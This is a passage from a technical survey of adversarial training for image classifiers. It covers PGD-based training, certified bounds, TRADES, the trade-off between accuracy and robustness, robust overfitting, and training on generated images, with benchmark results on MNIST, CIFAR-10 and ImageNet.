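They also acknowledged that PGD finds local peaks, which may not be the highest. They therefore applied the theorem to a smaller region in which the peak found by PGD is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss at that adversarial example but may leave a higher peak elsewhere unchanged. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) sets out a version of the theorem that permits kinks but still requires a true maximum. It gives an example in which using a point that is not a maximum produces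 a gradient of zero, so training stops.

Ties cause a subtler problem. If several changes give the same highest loss, the theorem no longer supplies a single gradient. It gives only the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a chosen direction h:

rate of change = max over all worst changes δ* of h · ∇θ g(θ, δ*)

Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against the gradient at any one of the worst changes would reduce φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a simple one in which g(θ, δ) = θδ and δ lies between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, g is zero for every δ, so every δ is a worst change. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the program moves θ below zero.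 This increases φ, which rises on both sides of zero.

The original proof showed that φ rises when the weights move along the gradient, but then assumed that φ must fall in the opposite direction. This is true of a smooth function but not at a kink.

In image classifiers, the loss around an image normally appears to have several peaks of nearly equal height. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around an image, the final losses were similar, but the peaks were about as far apart as random points in the region. The loss dipped along the straight line between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point. An attacker can use any of these peaks, but they are a greater concern for training because each may require a different change to the weights, and an update that lowers the loss at one peak can raise it at another.

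Latorre and colleagues proposed an update rule that follows the correct reading of the theorem and takes several worst-case changes into account. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still worked better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations using averages over the batch), both of which are very common. They say that current theory cannot explain this. The best support for the PGD update is therefore experimental. In the original paper, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

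### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training it correctly classified 99.2 per cent of clean test images and 6.4 per cent of those altered by an FGSM attack. For CIFAR-10 the researchers used a residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input, and made its layers ten times wider. Ordinary training gave 95.2 per cent accuracy on clean images and 3.5 per cent under 20-step PGD.

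The table gives the accuracy of both networks after PGD training, in per cent.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2 (40 steps) | 50.0 (7 steps) |
| PGD with more steps | 91.8 (100 steps) | 45.8 (20 steps) |
| PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts | 89.3 | – |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss | 94.0 (40 steps) | 46.8 (30 steps) |
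| Most effective transfer attack | 95.4 | 64.2 |

On MNIST, adding more steps and restarts to the attack caused errors on about 390 more of the 10,000 test images than the single 40-step run did. On CIFAR-10, changing the other settings of the 20-step attack made little further difference. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

The success of transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the network used to build them. Images made with PGD on an ordinarily trained copy of the network left accuracy at 86.0 per cent, barely below its level on clean images, while images made on a second PGD-trained copy cut it to 64.2 per cent. An attacker without the weights therefore does much better by first training a robust substitute.

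The MNIST network was small enough for the researchers to inspect its weights. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. In effect, the layer copied the image three times and set every value below some threshold to zero. This suits MNIST images, which are almost entirely black and white. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, but a threshold between those values still separates them. Photographs have no such gap, which helps explain the much lower figures on CIFAR-10. The researchers also built the filters in by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

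### The effect of network size

Kurakin and colleagues had found that training on iterative examples did not help on ImageNet, and suspected that their networks were too small. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label.

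A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes than one that only has to classify clean images correctly. To resist an l-infinity attack, it must place a whole box around each image on the correct side of the boundary, rather than a single point, and boxes from different classes can lie close together.

The researchers compared the ordinary residual network with the wider one on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the loss used for training, measured on the training images.

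| Training | Network | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary width | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 | 0.004 |
| Standard | Wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 | 0.004 |
| FGSM | Ordinary width | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.012 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.006 |
| PGD | Ordinary width | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 0.022 |

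The networks trained with FGSM showed label leaking. Extra width raised their clean accuracy by about three points and their FGSM accuracy by about four, but their PGD accuracy stayed at zero. With PGD training, extra width added almost eight points of clean accuracy but only about two points of PGD accuracy.

A training loss of 1.11 corresponds to a probability of 33 per cent for the correct label, and a loss of 0.022 to 98 per cent. The wide network had almost solved the min-max problem on its training images, yet the seven-step attack used in training still made it misclassify half of the test images. Its main remaining weakness was that its robustness did not carry over to new images, and later researchers worked on this largely by adding training data.

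### The public attack challenges

Mądry and colleagues invited others to break their networks in two open contests, *mnist challenge* (2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (2017). They published the training code and the network design but at first kept the weights secret, so entrants had to rely on transfer attacks. After a few months they released the weights and began ranking white-box attacks.

The most effective transfer attack on the MNIST network used AdvGAN, which trains a second network to produce adversarial changes, and reduced accuracy to 92.76 per cent. When the white-box contest opened in November 2017, the organisers' own attack, 100-step PGD with 50 random starts, reduced accuracy to 89.62 per cent, compared with 92.52 per cent for a single 100-step run. Over almost four years, entrants tried other losses, better starting points and methods for choosing the target class. They lowered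 accuracy to 88.00 per cent, or 162 more errors among 10,000 images. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reached 88.25 per cent. The small further drop agrees well with the conjecture that gradient-based attackers would find little that PGD had missed, at least for this network and with enough restarts.

On CIFAR-10, the most effective transfer attack used PGD on the organisers' public, adversarially trained network and reduced accuracy to 63.39 per cent. The white-box baseline, the organisers' 20-step PGD, reduced accuracy to 47.04 per cent in December 2017. In August 2018, PGD with ten random starts reduced it to 45.21 per cent, and a different attack reduced it to 44.71 per cent.

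RobustBench, the public leaderboard, lists a CIFAR-10 classifier from the paper with a clean accuracy of 87.14 per cent and a robust accuracy of 44.04 per cent under AutoAttack. The paper reported 45.8 per cent under 20-step PGD. The drop is less than two points, so the first evaluation was close to right. By comparison, some other defences lost 30 points or more under AutoAttack.

### The move to ImageNet

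Xie and colleagues (2018) brought large-scale PGD training to ImageNet in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They noticed that barely visible changes to an image cause a lot of noise in the network's feature maps, the grids of activations that its layers produce. They added blocks to the network that smooth these maps and trained the whole network with PGD.

Each block filters the feature map at its position in the network. The researchers compared mean, median and bilateral filters with non-local means, which worked best, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). A mean filter averages each position with its neighbours. Non-local means averages it with positions anywhere in the map and gives more weight to those with similar features, so noise tends to cancel while repeated patterns survive. Smoothing can also remove detail that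 the classifier needs, so the block adds the smoothed map back to the original.

Under ten-step PGD the network classified 55.7 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 27.9 per cent for the best earlier defence. The attacks were targeted at a randomly chosen wrong class, which made them easier to resist than untargeted attacks. Bai and colleagues list the 27.9 per cent for adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to a clean image and its altered version. They report that this defence proved ineffective because it changed the training objective in the wrong way, so it is a weak baseline. Both the smoothing and large-scale PGD training contributed to the 55.7 per cent, so the gain over the earlier defence does not measure the effect of smoothing alone.

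The network came first in the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, scoring 50.6 per cent on a secret set of ImageNet-like images against 48 attackers unknown to the team. The runner-up scored about ten points lower. The network's white-box accuracy fell from 55.7 per cent against ten PGD steps to 42.6 per cent against 2,000, so ten steps were clearly too few to find the highest loss on ImageNet.

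### Why PGD gives only a lower bound

Any change that PGD finds is one allowed change among many, so its loss can equal the maximum but never exceed it:

loss found by PGD ≤ highest loss within the budget

PGD training lowers the loss on the adversarial examples that the attack finds, but this is sure to lower the maximum loss only if the attack comes close to finding that maximum.

In one test on the MNIST network, with changes measured by Euclidean distance, PGD failed to find adversarial examples even when the changes were large enough to confuse a person. An attack that used only the network's decisions showed that the network was much more fragile than this result suggested. In a later version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues concluded that the network's threshold filters probably masked the gradients that PGD relies on.

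Stronger attacks continue to find a few more errors, even in well-studied networks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report accuracies for four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. Accuracy was 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Croce and Hein explain that combining attacks, as AutoAttack does, helps partly because two attacks can leave the same robust accuracy but succeed on different images.

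Cross-entropy causes another problem, which would remain even if PGD always found the maximum. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that the change with the highest cross-entropy need not cause an error. Suppose a ten-class network can end up in one of two states after an allowed change:

- The correct class has a probability of 0.40 and each of the others has about 0.07. The loss is 0.92, and the prediction is right.
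- The correct class has 0.48 and one wrong class has 0.52. The loss is 0.73, and the prediction is wrong.

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first state and reports that the network resisted.

Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different goal. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximises the margin

logit of class j − logit of the correct class

and then takes the largest result over all the wrong classes. If it is positive, the change causes an error. If the true maximum is zero or less, no adversarial example exists within the budget. The trainer continues to minimise cross-entropy, because it is an upper bound on the error rate and so bringing it down limits the errors. The trainer and the attacker then no longer optimise the same quantity, hence "non-zero-sum".

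On CIFAR-10 this attack matched AutoAttack. Training with it also avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images drops late in training while the training loss keeps improving. But the final model was only about as robust as one from standard adversarial training, so the mismatch between loss and error cannot be the main reason robust accuracy stays low. The attack needs a separate search for each wrong class, nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. Each search still follows gradients and can miss the highest margin.

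### Training on an upper bound

A guarantee requires an upper bound on the loss that any allowed change to an image can cause. Certified training computes such a bound for each image and minimises it instead of the loss found by an attack. If the upper bound on every wrong class's margin over the correct class is below zero, no allowed change can cause an error.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to obtain a bound. It tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Suppose a single pixel value x can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the network has two units:

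a = max(0, x − 0.4) and b = max(0, 0.6 − x)

Suppose the wrong class's margin is a + b − 0.3. Each unit lies between 0 and 0.2, so interval arithmetic gives a highest possible margin of 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 and cannot rule out an error. But a + b is always 0.2, so the margin is always −0.1 and the prediction is always right. The bound is too high because it is computed with both units at their maximum, which no single x can produce. In a deep network, such overestimates accumulate from layer to layer. Training on the bound therefore has to find weights that make the bound tight as well as low, which restricts what the network can learn.

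In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) replaced the kinked curve of each ReLU unit with a convex region that contains it. This let them efficiently compute a bound on how much an attack could raise the network's loss. On MNIST, they trained a network with a proven error rate below 5.8 per cent under any attack within a budget of 0.1. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, for networks with one hidden layer. At the same budget, they guaranteed an error rate of no more than 35 per cent. Both proofs cover a budget a third as large as the one Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST.

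Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, changed the attacker's problem instead. They replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on the distance between the original image x and the altered image z:

max over z of [ L(θ, z, y) − γ × (distance from x to z)² ]

If the loss is smooth and the penalty weight γ is large enough, this expression has a single peak. Gradient ascent then finds the true maximum, and Danskin's theorem applies without the problem of ties. The guarantee bounds the average loss for every data distribution within a certain distance of the original one. It doesn't certify any particular image, because an attacker could change some images a lot and leave others alone. The researchers proved moderate robustness with little extra computation, and for imperceptible changes their method matched or outperformed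 training methods without guarantees. Larger changes call for a smaller γ, and the expression may then have more than one peak.

RobustBench includes one network with proven robustness at the full CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, a five-layer classifier from 2020. The proof covers 32.24 per cent of the test images, and the network still classifies 32.64 per cent correctly under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But its accuracy on clean images is only 44.73 per cent, about the same as that of the PGD-trained classifier from 2017 under attack.

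### The present level

Most later progress came from variations on PGD training. One influential variant, TRADES, uses cross-entropy on the clean image and adds a penalty for the largest difference that an allowed change can make to the network's output. Bai and colleagues write this as

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the network's output and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty does not depend on the correct label, so researchers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

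The table lists some of the leading CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench. The figures are percentages, and robust accuracy is the best known estimate at a perturbation budget of 8/255 (TRADES used a slightly smaller one).

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69 | 59.53 |
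| 2020 | Larger network and extra images | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 93.68 | 73.71 |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July survey of the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, lists a different CIFAR-10 model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 93.6 per cent clean accuracy and 75.28 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse takes the top model in the table and, after training, adds an operation that removes small variations in its internal features. An attack that replaced the operation's misleading gradient with an approximation reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the original model's 73.71 per cent. The original model's figure is therefore the best robust accuracy that has held up. Bunzel's survey includes no CIFAR-10 model from after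 2024.

Results on other test sets are less favourable. Bunzel calculates an average robust accuracy of 53.44 per cent for the 98 CIFAR-10 models with an l-infinity budget and 32.12 per cent for the 38 CIFAR-100 models at the same budget. The average for the 30 ImageNet models is 46.69 per cent at 4/255. Reznik and colleagues examined four ImageNet classifiers, the strongest of which was a transformer with about 197 million weights. It classified 79.7 per cent of 1,000 clean images correctly and 62.3 per cent under AutoAttack. Its training used PGD with only three steps.

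## What does adversarial training cost?

Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and needs far more training images to work well.

### Computing time

The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues computes eight gradients per weight update, each requiring one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs only one such pair of passes per update, so PGD training takes about eight times as much computation. In general, training with a K-step attack multiplies the computation by about K + 1.

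The measured multiple can be a little lower. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), ordinary training of a CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts training with a ten-step attack at nine times the computation of ordinary training, not eleven. This is probably because an attack step needs only the gradient for the image, so the program can skip the gradients for the weights. Adversarial training on ImageNet required more computation than most laboratories had available. Xie and colleagues used 128 graphics cards to train their feature-denoising network with 30 attack steps, which took 31 times the computation of ordinary training.

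Shafahi and colleagues removed nearly all of this overhead by using each backward pass twice. A backward pass can supply the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image together, but PGD training uses only one of them at a time. "Free" adversarial training uses both:

1. The program adds the current change δ to a batch of images and makes one forward and one backward pass.
2. It updates the weights with the weight gradient.
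3. It moves δ by a full FGSM step, using the image gradient from the same pass, and clips δ to the budget.
4. It repeats this on the same batch, m times in all, then starts the next batch from the latest δ.

With m = 8, each image goes through eight attack steps, and the program updates the weights after each one. To keep the total computation the same, the program makes an eighth as many passes through the training set, so 200 epochs become 25, with each batch used eight times in a row. The image gradient is always slightly out of date, because the weights have changed by the time the program uses the new δ.

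The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD with ten random starts.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45 | 33.41 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83 | 40.73 | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96 | 46.33 | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94 | 45.94 | 785 |
| PGD with seven steps | 87.25 | 45.53 | 5,418 |

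With eight repeats, free training was slightly more robust than PGD training and took about a seventh of the time, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. On CIFAR-100, it had both higher robustness and higher clean accuracy than PGD training.

On ImageNet, free training was faster than PGD training but gave lower robust accuracy for the same network. At a budget of 4/255, free training of a ResNet-50 took 3,016 minutes on four graphics cards and gave 31.8 per cent robust accuracy, while PGD training with only two steps took 10,435 minutes and gave 36.3 per cent. A larger network, ResNet-152, reached 36.0 per cent with free training but took 2.4 times as long as the ResNet-50, which cancelled more than half of the time saved. When Wong and colleagues proposed one-step training from a random start, they pointed out that free training still needed more than ten hours for CIFAR-10 and two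 days for ImageNet.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the clean accuracy of the robust network but not that of a comparable ordinary one. To measure the difference, Bunzel compared the 186 models in the *VanillaBench* survey with several baselines. Some came from Papers with Code, a website that lists benchmark results: the best model, the median model, the median of the top ten, and the best model up to the year the robust one appeared. Another baseline was an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

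The table gives mean differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The last column leaves out the models for which Bunzel had to use a similar architecture.

| Test set and budget | Robust models | Against the best model | Against the median model | Against matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
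| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The comparison with matched architectures comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but 94 of the 184 baselines Bunzel found are for a related network rather than the same one. For example, the survey compares robust WideResNet-70-16 models with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, which is much smaller. The ImageNet matches are all exact, but only ten of the 38 CIFAR-100 models have an exact match, so the 14.0 points may reflect the particular ten models as much as the effect of adversarial training.

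The ordinary accuracies also come from different papers and model collections, which used different training recipes. For many ImageNet architectures, Bunzel used the original published weights instead of newer ones from an improved recipe. The gap to a well-trained ordinary network is therefore probably larger than 8.5 points.

The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6 per cent, compared with 77.4 per cent for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models under the l-infinity budget trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points, about half the average gap for all 98 robust models under that budget.

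### Can a classifier be both accurate and robust?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can be both robust and accurate. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95 per cent of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

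With d = 10,000, η is 0.03. The sign of one weak feature then matches the label only 51.2 per cent of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, so the expected average lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9 per cent of the time without the first feature.

An attacker who can move every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can change the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 for an input with label +1. Their average then lies three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy drops to 0.1 per cent. A classifier that uses only the first feature keeps its 95 per cent accuracy, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

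A cleverer mixture of the features cannot escape the conflict. After the attack, an input whose first feature is right looks exactly like an unattacked input with the opposite label whose first feature is wrong. Inputs with a wrong first feature make up 5 per cent of clean data. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy makes errors on 1 per cent of the data, so it can follow the first feature on at most a fifth of those inputs. Under attack it will then follow the first feature just as rarely when that feature is right, which limits its robust accuracy to a fifth of 95 per cent, or 19 per cent. The general bound for this problem is

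robust accuracy ≤ 19 × clean error rate

At 96 per cent clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 76 per cent. More training data cannot raise this limit, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the data distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues also ran experiments with training sets of different sizes. With few images, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, because the altered images served as extra examples. As the training set grew, the benefit disappeared, and clean accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. This fits their account, in which an ordinary network gains accuracy from weak patterns that a robust network can't use, but it doesn't prove that the same bound applies to photographs.

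### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training method that lets the user choose between the two goals. They split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within the budget of a decision boundary. A network with 90 per cent clean accuracy and 50 per cent robust accuracy has a clean error of 10 per cent and a boundary error of 40 per cent.

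They gave their own example of a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class alternates in stripes as wide as the attacker's budget. A classifier that follows the stripes gets every clean input right, but an attacker can always push an input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always predicts the same class scores 50 per cent on both measures.

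The TRADES loss has one term for each part of the error. Cross-entropy on the clean image x keeps the clean error low. A penalty for changes in the network's output, weighted by 1/λ, pushes decision boundaries away from the data. PGD searches for the most damaging altered image, starting from x plus a tiny amount of random noise, because at x itself the output has not changed and the gradient of the penalty is zero.

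A small λ gives more weight to robustness. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 20-step PGD as the attack:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

As 1/λ increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by four. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only six points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another five. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range.

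With a wider network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.9 per cent clean accuracy and 56.6 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 87.3 and 47.0 per cent for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, reports a better trade-off from a different loss, a smooth variant from the family that includes cross-entropy, which beat TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy in every setting tested.

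### Two replies

In both invented problems, an attacker can make an input of one class look like an input of another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is possible with real images by measuring the l-infinity distance between each image and the nearest image of a different class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance in the training set was 0.212, and the budget is 0.031. On MNIST, the smallest distance was 0.737, so even changing two digits of different classes by up to 0.3 each could not make them identical. On Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a set of photographed digits, the smallest distance was 0.094 after three faulty examples were removed.

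If classes lie this far apart, a robust and accurate classifier exists. One such classifier gives each image the label of the class whose images lie nearest. A CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from every other. After an attack of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed has no such gap, because normal distributions with different means always overlap.

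But this classifier requires access to every image in each class, including the test images. The l-infinity distance also depends only on the one value where two images differ most, so photographs of different things are almost certain to be far apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on all possible images. They showed that a good classifier exists for these test sets, but not that a network can learn it from the training images.

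They blamed the remaining loss of accuracy on training methods that generalise poorly. On CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network classified 99.8 per cent of clean training images correctly but only 83.5 per cent of test images. Under attack, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 50 points. They added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. For TRADES on SVHN, with 1/λ = 3, this raised clean accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent and robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent. Since dropout improved both, the original network had not reached an unavoidable limit. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and dropout slightly reduced robust accuracy with PGD training.

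Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, traced the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the loss. Min-max training compares the network's output for the altered image x′ with the correct label for the original image x. This trains the network to give the same answer for every allowed alteration of x, even those that change the correct answer.

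Suppose the true probability of class A is 0.5 at x and rises to 0.7 at the edge of the region. The usual loss compares the network's output at the edge with the 0.5 at x, so it is higher for a network that correctly outputs 0.7 at the edge than for one that wrongly outputs 0.5 everywhere. Pang and colleagues proposed the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which instead compares the network's output at x′ with the true probabilities at x′. Under this definition, a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly robust.

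In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 training examples, training with the usual loss produced probabilities that were too smooth, while SCORE came close to the true ones. For photographs, nobody knows the true probabilities at x′, so Pang and colleagues used bounds that relate SCORE to the usual loss, and trained with squared differences between probabilities. This put their networks near the top of RobustBench at the time, but the networks still lost clean accuracy. With a million generated images, their largest CIFAR-10 network had 88.6 per cent clean accuracy and 63.7 per cent robust accuracy. The new definition removed the conflict between accuracy and robustness for a model with full knowledge of the data, which a network trained on a limited sample does not have.

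### Why robust training needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that the number of examples can be the obstacle even when a robust and accurate classifier exists. They studied two classes that differ only in their average, with the same random noise around each. The problem has d features, and they set the noise so that a single training example is enough for 99 per cent clean accuracy. For robust accuracy, the number of examples has to grow roughly in proportion to

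ε² × √d

No learning method does appreciably better than guessing under attack if it has fewer than about √d / log d training examples, where d is the number of values in each image. The square root of d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, but the bounds contain unknown constants, so they cannot directly predict how many examples real data would require.

An example shows why robustness can require more training data. Take 10,000 features whose average is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 4. A learner with one example from the first class can use that example's feature values as the weights of a linear classifier. On new clean inputs from that class, the score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,650, so errors are extremely rare. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.5 can lower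 the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 33,000, mostly because of noise, so the score falls by about 16,500 and nearly every answer is wrong. If the learner averages 16 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks and their absolute sum falls to about 11,700. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, and nearly every answer stays right.

Robustness is easier to learn on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are black or white. Schmidt and colleagues modelled MNIST with features that are always +1 or −1. In this model, a linear classifier needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate, but a classifier that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1 and needs no extra examples. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had learned similar threshold filters. On CIFAR-10, trained networks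 are much less robust on test images than on training images, and Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the training set might be too small.

### Robust overfitting

Extra epochs of adversarial training can seriously reduce a network's robust accuracy on test images, whereas ordinary networks can usually train for a long time without losing test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8 per cent soon after epoch 100, when the program first reduced the size of its weight updates, and then fell to 48.6 per cent. They named this effect robust overfitting. It develops gradually and affects PGD training, unlike the sudden collapse of one-step training.

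| Test set and l-infinity budget | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the best weights. Early stopping accounts for much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over PGD training. The published robust accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 56.6 per cent, and PGD training matched this when Rice and colleagues stopped it early. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4 per cent. They chose the stopping point using the test images, which slightly inflates the peak figures for both methods.

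They also tried penalising large weights, blanking out part of a training image, and blending pairs of training images. None of these did better than stopping early. Only additional unlabelled images gave a better peak, although the results then varied widely from one epoch to the next.

Pang and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which they present as an insight rather than a conclusive account. In their one-dimensional test, training with the usual loss at first reduced the self-consistent error as well. Once the usual loss fell below the amount by which the true probabilities vary within the allowed region, the network had become smoother than the data and the self-consistent error began to rise.

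### Generated images

Because labelled photographs are scarce, researchers turned to image generators. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images step by step. They trained it on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used it to generate up to 50 million more. Each training batch for the classifier contained 20 to 30 per cent original images and the rest generated ones. An epoch still covered 50,000 images, so it took no longer than before.

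The table compares WideResNet-70-16 networks under AutoAttack at 8/255. The row without generated images comes from earlier work by Gowal and colleagues.

| Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 1 million | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| 5 million | 800 | 92.58 | 67.92 |
| 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together, which suggests that much of the earlier trade-off came from too little training data. The number of epochs also rose, so not all of the gain in the table came from the images. But longer training would normally have caused robust overfitting, and Wang and colleagues report that the generated images eliminated it.

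Image quality mattered as much as quantity. A smaller network had reached 63.38 per cent robust accuracy with 100 million images from an older generator. With one million images from the newer generator, it reached 63.35 per cent in a fifth of the epochs, and its clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher.

A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 uses no photographs beyond the original 50,000. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learning method, including those that generate images from the sample first. The gains therefore show that PGD training had not extracted all the useful information in the original images, which supports Yang and colleagues' criticism of the training methods. Training the generator on additional images helps further. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet, a generator trained on that set alone raised robust accuracy from 21.6 to 23.4 per cent, and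 one trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.3 per cent.

### How far more scale can go

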